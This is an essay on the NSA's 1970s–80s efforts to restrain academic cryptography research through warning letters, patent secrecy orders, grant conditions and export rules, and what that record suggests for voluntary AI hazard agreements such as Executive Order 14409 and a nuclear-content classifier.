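# Voluntary government review of cryptography research and what it predicts for AI hazard controls

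## Background: code research in the 1970s and AI agreements today

In voluntary prepublication review, authors choose to show a paper to the government before it is published and are free to ignore the advice they get. The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran such a review for academic work on cryptography, the study of codes, for about a decade from 1981. In June 2026 the agency took on a similar task in artificial intelligence (AI). Under Executive Order 14409, its director uses a classified test to decide which AI models are dangerous enough for the government to want to see them early. Companies also take part by choice, and at least one, Anthropic, already runs a filter that it built with government weapons experts. The cryptography review has ended and the NSA has since declassified much of its own account of it, so the record offers some evidence of how well such voluntary agreements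 work over time.

### The NSA's two missions

The NSA intercepts and deciphers the communications of foreign governments, and it protects the secret communications of the United States. Both jobs use the same mathematics, so research outside the agency could harm either one. Wallerstein's background study for the US National Academies, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), lists three harms that officials feared from open publication. A foreign government might adopt a published method that the NSA could not break, or learn from a paper that its existing codes were weak and replace them. A paper might also help somebody break American codes.

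In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, his classified lectures for newcomers to the NSA, Boak (1981) thought it likely that first-class American mathematicians would end up teaching foreign targets to protect themselves, and only possible that they would expose a flaw in American systems. Except for the one-time system, which uses up a random key as long as the message, none of the NSA's approved ciphers came with a proof of security. The others had only survived the attacks that the agency's staff could think of, and outsiders might think of another. Replacing a broken cipher would also have been slow. According to Wallerstein, some American encoding equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last through 2030.

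Secrecy made the dispute hard to argue in public. Boak gave the example of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had approved for unclassified data. He would not say whether the NSA could break it, because foreign governments would learn an upper limit on the agency's skill from a "no" and a lower limit from a "yes". Secrecy also hindered researchers who wanted to cooperate. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they would not tell him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute.

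### How public-key cryptography ended a near-monopoly

By the early 1950s the NSA had what Boak called a "near-monopoly" on cryptography in the United States, which it kept until about 1970, when people outside the agency began to need codes. In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a declassified internal NSA history, Johnson (1998) traces one commercial line of work to 1971, when Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to secure a cash dispenser. Computer fraud was growing, and the Privacy Act of 1974 required federal agencies to protect the records they held on citizens. IBM's work led to DES in 1977.

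DES also led researchers to distrust the NSA. Hellman and other academics suspected that the agency had weakened the cipher, which its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, publicly denied. But according to Corrigan-Gibbs, declassified documents show that the NSA had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so cutting eight bits made an exhaustive search 256 times easier.

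The larger break was what is now called public-key cryptography, which Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie published in November 1976. In every earlier system, the sender and receiver had to share a secret key before they could communicate. A government could send keys by courier, but a bank couldn't do that for customers it had never met. In public-key cryptography, each person has two matching keys, publishing one and keeping the other private. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

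In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system, known by their initials as RSA. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, while recovering them from their product can take impractically long. For example, someone picks the primes 3 and 11, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a correspondent cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. The private exponent 7 is easy to find for anyone who knows the primes, because 3 × 7 has to leave a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The obvious attack for an eavesdropper is to factor 33, which is easy. But RSA called for primes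 of about 100 digits, and in 1977 nobody had published a quick way to factor the product of two primes that large.

Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified, and an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs adds, "Now it was out in the open." In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA for general readers, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. That October Hellman presented his group's newest work at a symposium at Cornell University, although an NSA employee had written to the organisers' professional society warning of prosecution. Nothing happened to him, and by then the ideas had spread too widely for anyone to contain.

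The agency's experts were slow to see how much this one mattered. As late as 1981, Boak was telling recruits that public-key systems needed clumsily long keys and let impostors pose as legitimate senders, and he was "not yet prepared" to call them the wave of the future. RSA, a public-key system, went on to secure most encrypted internet traffic. Early review offers little protection if the reviewer can recognise a dangerous paper only in hindsight.

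### The case for restraint and the case for publication

Inman took over the NSA in July 1977, just as the warning letter went out. In January 1979 he put the agency's case to a meeting of the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, in what Johnson describes as the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that uncontrolled circulation of knowledge about codes carried "serious dangers to our broad national interests". He also conceded, as directors usually did not, that the NSA would hardly still be in the business if it did not sometimes break a foreign code. He argued that unrestrained public discussion threatened both those successes and the government's ability to keep its own information safe. He wanted talks with the researchers, free exchange of most technical work, and government restrictions only in the hardest cases.

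At first Inman could not see why anyone outside government wanted codes, so he went to California to ask. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the only other early buyers he knew of were drug dealers.

In a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer, Hellman granted that tight control of cryptography had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that circumstances had since changed. Businesses now kept their records on computers, which exposed them to theft and exposed citizens to surveillance, so he argued that weak commercial codes were themselves "an internal national security threat". Other academics argued on principle that scholars may research and publish what they please. They also objected that nobody could clearly define what counted as research on codes, which Boak accepted as a real practical difficulty. Mathematicians who study computational complexity, the question of which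 problems are hard for computers, were working on much the same problems without any interest in codes.

The argument about freedom also involved a factual question, which was whether published codes would protect more American traffic than they hid foreign traffic. Some of the best evidence for the researchers came from inside the NSA. Boak told his audience that most American military voice communications and almost all of the civilian government's were still unprotected, and that cheap commercial equipment might bring a net gain even if it was second-rate. Johnson records that when the agency debated its part in DES, some staff held that securing one's own communications mattered more in the long run than reading the enemy's. Wallerstein suggested that foreign agents might tamper with financial data, in which case too much secrecy would cause the damage it was supposed to prevent.

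Inman later partly accepted this view. Decades afterwards, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, because there was little demand for them. He said that if he faced the same choice again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could get strong codes into use. This does not prove that he was wrong in 1979, because any intelligence the NSA did lose is probably still secret, and he could not have known that demand would be so weak.

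### What an AI hazard agreement contains

The AI agreements of the 2020s arose from a similar worry, that a system open to everyone will give dangerous help to a few people. Each agreement has one or more of three components.

A hazard definition is the rule or test that marks knowledge, requests or models as dangerous. A hazard filter is the system, usually AI software called a classifier, that applies a definition to what people type and what the model answers. Early access means government staff can examine a model before the public gets it.

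Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, has all three. NNSA staff began testing the company's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024 (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). The NNSA also wrote the definition, a list of nuclear risk indicators. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and concerning ones (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and announced it in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). Anthropic now runs the classifier on live Claude traffic.

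It helps to distinguish the list that defines what to flag from the classifier that applies it, because they fail in different ways. If the list omits a route to a weapon, even a flawless classifier will not flag it. An inaccurate classifier will produce false positives even if the list is sound, such as flagging a student who asks about reactors. Better software can fix the classifier, but only people who know about weapons can fix the list, and most of them work for governments.

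Executive Order 14409 covers a definition and early access but includes no filter. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may volunteer a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and that section may not be read as a mandatory licence. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not disclose the contents, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A top official said the NSA wanted access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

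### Papers, inventions, models and requests

How well a review works depends on what is being reviewed. A paper is a finished text that an expert can read in full, and once it is published nobody can take it back. By Wallerstein's count, cryptography produced fewer than a hundred papers a year in the early 1980s. An invention reaches the government through a patent application. The law then lets officials issue a secrecy order forbidding the inventor to disclose it, a power they lack over most papers.

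Nobody can read an AI model from start to finish, so testers question it and observe what it does. An ability they never thought to test can surface months later. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still patch or withdraw it, but releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is as final as publication in a journal. A user's request is much smaller than a model, but requests are so numerous that only software can judge them, within seconds, and users take no part when the company and the government agree on the rules.

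In December 2026, the research at issue was again mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Three days before the announcement, the NSA had revealed that AI companies had made such discoveries (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Neither company will publish its methods (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026).

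Whether the government also tried to stop the research is in dispute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed that account, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. In 1977 the NSA faced professors whose papers were ready for the printer, whereas this time a handful of companies held the results and had come to the government first.

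### Timeline, 1975 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | A researcher asks whether only the NSA may fund work on codes; lawyers at the National Science Foundation find no basis for the idea | Wallerstein |
| November 1976 | Diffie and Hellman publish the idea of public-key cryptography | Johnson |
| January 1977 | The National Bureau of Standards publishes DES | Boak |
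| July 1977 | An NSA employee warns a professional society that papers on codes may break export law | Johnson |
| August 1977 | *Scientific American* describes RSA | Corrigan-Gibbs |
| October 1977 | Hellman presents his group's work at Cornell | Corrigan-Gibbs |
| June 1978 | The government lifts a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a Wisconsin academic | Wallerstein |
| January 1979 | Inman makes the NSA's public case for restraint | Johnson |
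| 1980 | The American Council on Education sets up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which goes on to design the voluntary review | Wallerstein |
| 1981–1982 | The NSA handles about 46 papers under the review | Wallerstein |
| Early 1990s | The review falls apart after about a decade | Corrigan-Gibbs |
| April 2024 | The NNSA starts testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge | Axios |
| August 2025 | Anthropic announces the nuclear classifier | Axios |
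| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 1 August 2026 | The White House meets its deadline for the voluntary testing framework and keeps the contents secret | Constantin |
| 2 December 2026 | The NSA reveals that AI companies have made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use | PBS News |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that unreleased models found the weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI |
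| 6 December 2026 | Axios reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause such research | VandeHei |
| 8 December 2026 | The NSA denies that it is slowing AI | Barrett |

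## Choosing a means of control: warnings, secrecy orders and grants

The NSA could try to stop cryptography research done outside the agency by influencing the grant before the work began, asking for secrecy when somebody applied for a patent, or threatening researchers before they published. People at the agency did all three between 1975 and 1982, though the man who made the threat apparently acted without orders. His threat had the weakest legal basis of the three and was the first to be reported in the newspapers.

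### The Meyer letter

In early July 1977 E. K. Gannett, who ran publishing services at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), received the letter warning of prosecution over the Cornell symposium from J. A. Meyer, a member in Bethesda, Maryland. The warning covered the speakers and perhaps the institute itself, and cited the Arms Export Control Act, according to *Privacy, cryptography and free research* (Unger, 1977). Regulations under the act required a licence to export anything on a munitions list. The list included coding and decoding devices and the related technical data, according to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980). Meyer accused the IEEE of "publishing and exporting" articles on the subject.

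He named no authors, but he listed the journal issues that carried Martin Hellman's articles. He also cited the laws on atomic secrets and classified information, according to Corrigan-Gibbs. He gave only his home address, but Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, reporters from *Science* magazine, discovered that he worked for the NSA.

Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who went through the possible charges. Neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified research on codes. The arms export law might cover a talk about an algorithm if a court read it broadly, but Schwartz doubted that such a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge, and government lawyers were soon questioning this too. He concluded that the group could go on publishing, but added that there was "at least one contrary view". Hellman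 also remembered being told, less formally, that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

This advice came three days before the symposium, where two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, had papers to give. Students normally present their own work, but Schwartz recommended that these two not do so. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would harm a new PhD more than a tenured professor. The students still wanted to speak, but changed their minds after talking to their families. At Cornell they stood on the stage while Hellman gave both papers. The IEEE's officers had considered the letter and gone ahead with the meeting.

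The letter changed who spoke at Cornell, but the audience still heard the same material. It most affected the two people with the least institutional protection, and silencing them would not have kept anything secret.

In April 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, reported that Meyer had written on his own initiative, without prompting from any NSA official. Its staff had interviewed people at the agency and the IEEE and read more than 200 pages of documents. The study was classified, and the public received only a four-page summary.

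Even if Meyer acted alone, he could alarm a university because the law was unclear even to specialists. The Senate summary listed parts of the Atomic Energy Act among the rules that people thought affected cryptology, which the House Committee on Government Operations found inexplicable. The senators also concluded that vague regulations were creating uncertainty that was bad for research. Nobody at Stanford could be sure that Meyer was wrong, and they needed a lawyer to tell them that he probably was.

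### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

A secrecy order had a statute behind it. An inventor who gets a patent publishes the invention and in return receives the exclusive right to use it for a fixed period, which was 17 years in 1980. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 an order suspends that exchange, and the inventor gets no patent while it lasts. The House Committee on Government Operations described the procedure as it stood in 1980:

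1. **Screening.** Patent Office examiners with security clearances inspect every application and compare it with lists of sensitive fields that the defence agencies supply. Some 30 professionals and 20 clerks did this work, in a unit known informally as "the secret group".
2. **Referral.** If a government agency has a property interest in the invention, that agency may ask for an order. If none has, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to the defence agencies whenever he thinks that disclosure might harm national security.
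3. **Decision.** If the head of a defence agency then gives the opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner has to issue the order. He has no power to test that opinion.
4. **Penalty.** An inventor who wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of $10,000, two years in prison, or both, and may lose the application. Dropping the application does not help, because under the Patent Office's regulations the order applies to the subject matter.
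5. **Renewal.** An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it each year by stating that the national interest still requires it. During a declared national emergency, orders run on without review until six months after the emergency ends.
6. **Appeal.** The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the regulations require a petition to lift the order first.

Secrecy orders needed an annual review to be renewed, except during a national emergency. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 lasted until September 1978, so for 27 years no order needed that review. One patent application from 1933 had been under an order since 1947, at the NSA's request. From 1958 to 1980, three appeals reached the Department of Commerce, and in each case the order had ended before the secretary ruled. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

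Inventors could claim compensation for secrecy orders, but few did. The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, while the armed services' patent board had requested 41,432 orders since 1940. Defence agencies held that an order caused the owner no loss if the invention was meant only for the government and the government chose not to use it.

The Patent Office had one informal check on secrecy orders. Rene Tegtmeyer, the assistant commissioner for patents, called his office's role "basically ministerial" in the committee's hearings, published as *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). But if his staff knew that an invention was already in print, they told the agency, and in 1979 such information led agencies to withdraw 15 orders.

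Tegtmeyer's figures for the 1979 fiscal year also show how narrow the process was. Of 107,409 applications, examiners referred 4,829 to the defence agencies, and 243 ended in secrecy orders, about one referral in twenty. Two hundred of those 243 already had security markings when they arrived, and most of these came from the government or its contractors, who knew their work was secret. The remaining 43 were the difficult cases, because an order could surprise the applicant. The officials who ran the system called inventors from outside the classified world "John Does".

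The number of secrecy orders in force rose from 3,435 in the middle of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then fell to 4,109 by the start of 1978. When the emergency ended and agencies had to justify each order, they renewed 3,300. By the end of the 2020 fiscal year the number had risen to 5,915, according to a Federation of American Scientists count quoted in a reader's comment on a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021). Agencies issued only 45 new orders in 2020, down from 121 in 2016, so most of those in force were old orders that had been repeatedly renewed.

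For cryptography, a larger gap than any of these was that the act applied only to people who wanted a patent. The government's own best inventors knew this and avoided applying. In 1937 the Army's Signal Corps decided that two machines by William Friedman, its leading codebreaker, were too important to describe in a patent application. A professor who wanted credit for being first, rather than royalties, could also avoid the act by sending the idea to a journal.

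### The order on George Davida

George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, paid for some of the work. As was usual at the university, Davida signed the patent rights over to its research foundation, which applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The order gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal.

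Davida told the House Committee on Government Operations what it was like to receive a secrecy order at a university. He first heard of it by telephone, while several students waiting in his office listened. His department's secretary might already have sent the technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a proposal to the NSF. The order required him to name the people he had sent the report to, which would draw his colleagues into the secret. He also worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked it.

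The university's chancellor wrote to the NSF director for help. Before the director could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had the story. The *New York Times* then picked it up, and journalists called from Canada and Britain. On 15 June a one-paragraph notice cancelled the order.

Inman later called the order a bureaucratic error. A middle manager had made the decision, nobody inside the agency could challenge it, and the material turned out to be in the open literature already. But he rejected the complaint about academic freedom as a "bum rap". He argued that anyone who seeks a patent means to share the idea only for profit, and that if Davida had published in a journal there would have been "no question of a secrecy order".

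Davida replied that most of any profit would have gone to the university, where it could pay for more research. By Inman's own account, the agency would have left the device alone if it had appeared in a journal, so a researcher could avoid the law by publishing. If the device was dangerous, it would have been equally dangerous in a journal. The House committee objected to the other half of the defence, that a middle manager had blundered, because the act makes the head of the agency responsible for the opinion behind each order. Davida later joined the Study Group and cast its only dissenting vote.

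### The order on Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler

The second case was less clear-cut, and Inman decided it himself. Carl Nicolai and three friends in Seattle had spent their evenings and weekends building a voice scrambler, the Phasorphone, in a garage. The idea went back to a 1960 article in *Analog* magazine. An ordinary radio signal uses a regular wave, so anyone who knows the frequency can listen. In this scheme, the transmitter and receiver used irregular waveforms that followed the same hidden sequence, and a listener had to have that sequence and be exactly in step with it to hear anything useful. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the scrambler was meant for citizens' band and marine radio and would have cost about $200, while comparably secure devices cost several thousand.

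The inventors applied for a patent on 20 October 1977 and received a secrecy order in April 1978, on or about the same day as Davida. For a time the Patent Office told them that the Army was responsible. Their representative in Washington later learned from government files that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA had requested the order.

The NSA's staff had disagreed too. An internal history from 1996, the subject of Schneier's post *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, describes the split, and the reader who supplied the count of secrecy orders quoted the passage. The research directorate and the directorate that protected American communications both thought the device should not be secret. Howard Rosenblum, who headed the second, said that Nicolai had made sophisticated use of well-known techniques. He argued that so many unclassified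 systems of the kind already existed that it was too late to keep the technology secret. The operations directorate, on the intelligence side, thought the invention potentially dangerous. Inman sided with operations, choosing to "err on the side of national security".

Inman's account of the procedure is hard to reconcile with the dates. He told *Science* that he had set up a senior review of secrecy requests after press coverage brought the Davida case to his attention, and that Nicolai's application had gone through this new review. But the two orders went out at about the same time, before the press had covered Davida's. Either the review already existed and missed Davida's case, or Inman was describing a second look at Nicolai's device.

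When the inventors asked the reasons for the order, the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Silver, answered that they were classified. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington wrote on the inventors' behalf to the agency in June and to the Secretary of Commerce in September, asking that they at least get a hearing. No hearing took place. The group then went to *Science*, which ran the story on 8 September, and the Associated Press followed. Nicolai charged that the order looked like part of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. On 11 October the Patent Office lifted the order, and the NSA explained that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived".

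By then the inventors had only a few days left to apply for foreign patents and could afford only one application, in Canada. They had spent $33,000 on the device and $30,000 on lawyers. Inman was unsympathetic, and told Congress that their publicity had helped market the scrambler, since buyers would assume that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be worth having.

Inman's rule of choosing secrecy when his experts disagreed meant that people outside the agency would bear nearly all the harm from a mistake. It also let any one directorate get an order by objecting, even when the staff who knew most about protecting communications thought the order pointless. As far as the record shows, the NSA learned nothing new about the device between April and October. Rosenblum's argument was available from the start, and the intervening events were a senator's letters and a run of press stories.

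### Who would pay for research on codes?

Grants gave the government a gentler form of control. Researchers have no right to a grant, and a foundation that rejects a proposal does not forbid the research. But this control was hard for the NSA to use because the money belonged to the NSF.

In June 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, a programme officer at the foundation, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Weingarten wrote to the foundation's lawyers that he would hold up new grants in the field until they answered. Six days later they replied that they could find no such statute. The NSA's legal office knew of none either.

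Accounts differ on whether this was an attempt by the agency to stop the grants. In the House Committee on Government Operations report, which quotes Weingarten's memo, the grantee asserted the NSA's authority, which reads like pressure through a go-between. In Wallerstein's account, the grantee only asked whether the NSA had that authority. The report's version is better supported because the memo was written at the time. But nothing in the memo shows that the NSA had sent the grantee, and the agency's lawyers disowned the claim as soon as they heard it.

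On 20 April 1977, two NSA officials, David Boak, who wrote the classified lectures, and Cecil Corry, visited Weingarten and revived the claim, suggesting that a presidential directive gave the agency "control" over all cryptographic work. Weingarten told them that he had checked this two years before. They dropped the matter but remarked that they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to send them proposals for technical review, on condition that no review could be secret. He wrote in his notes that he would not accept advice of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

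On 11 May Corry wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to cooperate "in considering the security implications" of grant applications. John Pasta, who headed Weingarten's division, told his superiors that he had made no such agreement and did not feel qualified to judge security implications. Weingarten had warned in his notes that informal agreements with the NSA were a bad idea, and within three weeks the two sides remembered this one differently. Pasta waited until 28 November to send Corry the NSF's version in writing: the NSA would receive proposals for information, its comments would count as ordinary reviews, and applicants could see them, unsigned, on request.

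The Senate committee that cleared Meyer's superiors also found that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse anyone money, though some NSA officials had expressed concern about particular proposals. An internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs suggests that the agency's restraint was partly an oversight. Before the symposium at Cornell, NSA reviewers had approved a grant application from Ronald Rivest, who later used the money to develop RSA. According to the history, the application was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat", which implies that it would otherwise have tried to block the grant.

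In September 1978 Richard Atkinson, the NSF's director, suggested a friendlier plan, in which the NSA would start a small programme of unclassified university research, worth perhaps two or three million dollars. The foundation could then reduce its own support in the same areas. Inman replied two weeks later that taking responsibility for much of that work was a "most attractive" idea. Atkinson saw the plan as a way to avoid quarrels and bring in more research money from an agency that needed the results. Researchers had reason to be less pleased, since the agency that wanted secrecy would be funding their work.

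### The Adleman and Rivest proposals

That possibility became real on 14 August 1980, when Bruce Barnes of the NSF called Leonard Adleman, another inventor of RSA, and told him that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When Adleman asked why, Barnes said it was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called and offered him NSA funding for the work.

Adleman turned it down, saying he would not accept funds from the NSA "in the present climate". He had applied to a different agency. If the NSA wanted to classify his results and he refused, he thought it might cut off his money, and he would have no procedure for contesting that. Rivest, whose own proposal Inman had also picked out, was shocked that Adleman's work on computational complexity might count as cryptography. He thought that would move the boundary into basic computer science.

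Inman gave *Science* and the NSF different explanations. He told *Science* that the NSA wanted to start its own grants programme and that these two proposals had looked like good first choices. According to Wallerstein, who drew partly on a memorandum from the NSF director's office, Inman told the foundation in letters that summer that the NSA had concluded that open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security. Both explanations may be true, but the second makes Adleman's fear of classification look well founded.

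The foundation did not give way on the money. In November 1980 its acting director, Donald Langenberg, announced in *Science* and *Nature* that it would go on funding cryptography, coordinate with the NSA, and encourage the agency to run a programme of its own. On 9 December it approved Adleman's grant, with a new condition in the award letter that worked as follows:

- The researcher had to notify the NSF immediately of any results that might need to be classified.
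- Before publishing such results, he had to give the NSF the option of reviewing them.
- He had to hold back publication during the review, provided the government finished within 60 days of receiving the material.
- If the government classified the results, he had to help secure all the notes and papers.

The letter also said that the foundation expected basic research to be classified only in very rare instances. But the condition gave the government, for the first time, a contractual right to delay a paper by an academic who had never seen a secret document. Researchers had to guess which results "may require classification", a standard that only people with access to secrets could apply.

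MIT, where Rivest worked, objected when it saw the wording. The clause conflicted with the institute's policy on cryptographic research, and MIT thought it unnecessary because it already sent all its cryptographic results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. That practice gave the agency early notice but no power to delay a result, whereas the clause would have held the result back while officials decided what to do. The two sides negotiated acceptable wording, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981, more than nine months after Adleman received his.

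In April 1982 President Reagan signed a new executive order on classified information. It required grantees to protect results that they believed needed classification, so the first judgement was again left to the grantees, who were least able to make it.

### What the NSA paid for each tool, and what it got

The letter did not help the agency. No author withheld a paper, and the threat drew *Science* and the *New York Times* to a subject that few people had heard of. The researchers also learned that the press would support them. Hellman recalled that once the argument was about freedom to publish, "the press was all on our side". Even if the Senate was right that the agency had not sent the letter, it still hurt the agency, because readers saw an NSA employee's threat to professors as a threat from the NSA.

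Secrecy orders gained the agency little time. The order on Davida's device lasted eight weeks, when the material was already in print, and the order on Nicolai's lasted a little under six months. The orders led to two public retreats in one year. Boak later conceded in his lectures to recruits that the agency's classifiers were quite capable of claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none, and gave as an example their "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices". The orders also drove at least one group of inventors out of the patent system. Nicolai and his partners sold their next product, a pocket-sized encryption unit for home computers, without applying for a patent. To make the design harder to copy, they removed the identifying numbers from its parts and sealed the parts in epoxy. In January 1980 the State Department warned them that they would need a licence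 to export it, and they gave up on foreign sales.

Inman repaired the procedure by requiring a board of the NSA's most senior staff to agree to any request for secrecy. By 1980 the agency had cut its orders to seven, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. The House Committee on Government Operations commended him for these changes. However, the government kept the power to impose secrecy orders and later used it on work by Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA.

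The NSA gained the most from grants, the only one of the three tools that let it see NSF proposals before the research began. It made the first award from its own unclassified grants programme in the 1982 fiscal year, and joined the NSF in funding one project. According to the internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, Inman also got the Office of Naval Research, another large source of academic funding, to commit to coordinating its grants with the NSA. It is hard to tell how much research this steered, because funding agencies often don't have to explain a refusal. But the NSA's involvement made two of the best people in the field suspicious of the NSF as well. Adleman called the NSF's dealings with the NSA "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

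Some of the distrust predated these episodes. Boak wrote that attacks from a small group of academics were already bitter by the middle of 1976, a year before Meyer's letter, and that after Watergate people doubted whether an intelligence agency should have any say over citizens' privacy. In November 1977, before the NSA asked for either secrecy order, the White House reduced the agency's role by giving the Commerce Department the job of protecting communications unrelated to national security. Each later dispute made it harder for the NSA to ask researchers for a favour.

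## Checking the legal authority to restrain publication

The NSA had to ask researchers to cooperate voluntarily because no law clearly let the government stop the publication of an academic paper on cryptography. Secrecy orders applied only to people who sought patents. The espionage laws punished the disclosure of classified information, which academics didn't have, and prosecutors could use them only after publication. Pierce (1984) observed in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the damage would be complete by then. A trial might also reveal more damaging secrets than the paper had.

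That left the arms-export rules that Meyer had cited in his letter to the IEEE. They were broad enough to cover papers and talks, and the penalties were severe. But in May 1978 the government's own lawyers concluded that using them to restrict cryptographers' papers and talks was unconstitutional. When Inman publicly asked for discussions with cryptographers eight months later, the government could threaten them with prosecution but would have had trouble convicting them.

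### Why courts distrust bans before publication

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it is published. English governments once controlled printing through licences, and the jurist William Blackstone defined a free press as one without such controls. He thought writers should be free to publish what they liked but could be punished afterwards if it was unlawful. The US Supreme Court has largely read the First Amendment the same way. The Court allows some prior restraints, but the government has to overcome a "heavy presumption" against them.

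Judges worry that a licensing office can abuse its power without the public ever learning what it suppressed. Writers who depend on the office may also censor themselves to stay on good terms with it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas submit films to a board of censors, and it set out the safeguards that any such scheme needs:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and any temporary ban must be as brief as possible.
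- A court must rule promptly after hearing both sides.
- The government must bring the case and prove that the speech is unprotected.

The last requirement in *Freedman* is that the censor must either go to court or let the film be shown, whereas someone who is refused an ordinary licence has to sue to get it.

### How mathematics became an arms export

The State Department ran the export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A wilful violation could bring a $100,000 fine and two years in prison. Two definitions extended the rules to ideas as well as machines. "Technical data" included any unclassified information that somebody could use, or adapt for use, in designing or making an item on the munitions list. An "export" included disclosing technical data to a foreign national, even inside the United States, and the rules listed symposia as an example. So a mathematician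 who explained a new cipher to a seminar that included one foreign student was exporting technical data.

The rules exempted information already on sale or in public libraries, but they made authors responsible for getting the government's approval to publish new results. If the State Department refused a licence, an author could appeal only within the department, which never had to go to court.

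President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department about these rules. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on 11 May 1978 in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. It found the rules "unconstitutional insofar as they establish a prior restraint on disclosure of cryptographic ideas" by private scientists and mathematicians. Its main objection was that the licensing scheme had no meaningful safeguards. The office left open whether a better-designed scheme could lawfully stop a dangerous paper.

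The opinion was not binding, and the State Department did not rewrite the rules, but two later events narrowed them. The first was a 1978 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states on Edler Industries, which had sent missile technology to a French company after the State Department refused it a licence. The judges upheld the rules but limited them to data directly related to a specific item on the list, and to people who knew or had reason to know of the forbidden use. They treated the offence as the conduct of helping a foreign company get military equipment. That August, Larry Hammond, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote that the ruling helped with blueprints but did not settle the question for cryptographic ideas.

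In February 1980, the State Department explained in a newsletter how it interpreted the rules. It said they did not cover general mathematics or basic theory but did cover algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", which described much of what academics were publishing. Under this interpretation, researchers could publish within the United States without approval but needed it to present the same material to foreign nationals. Miles Foy of the Justice Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Edler ruling went a long way towards curing the constitutional problem and that the newsletter helped to some extent, but he confirmed that the regulation itself had not changed.

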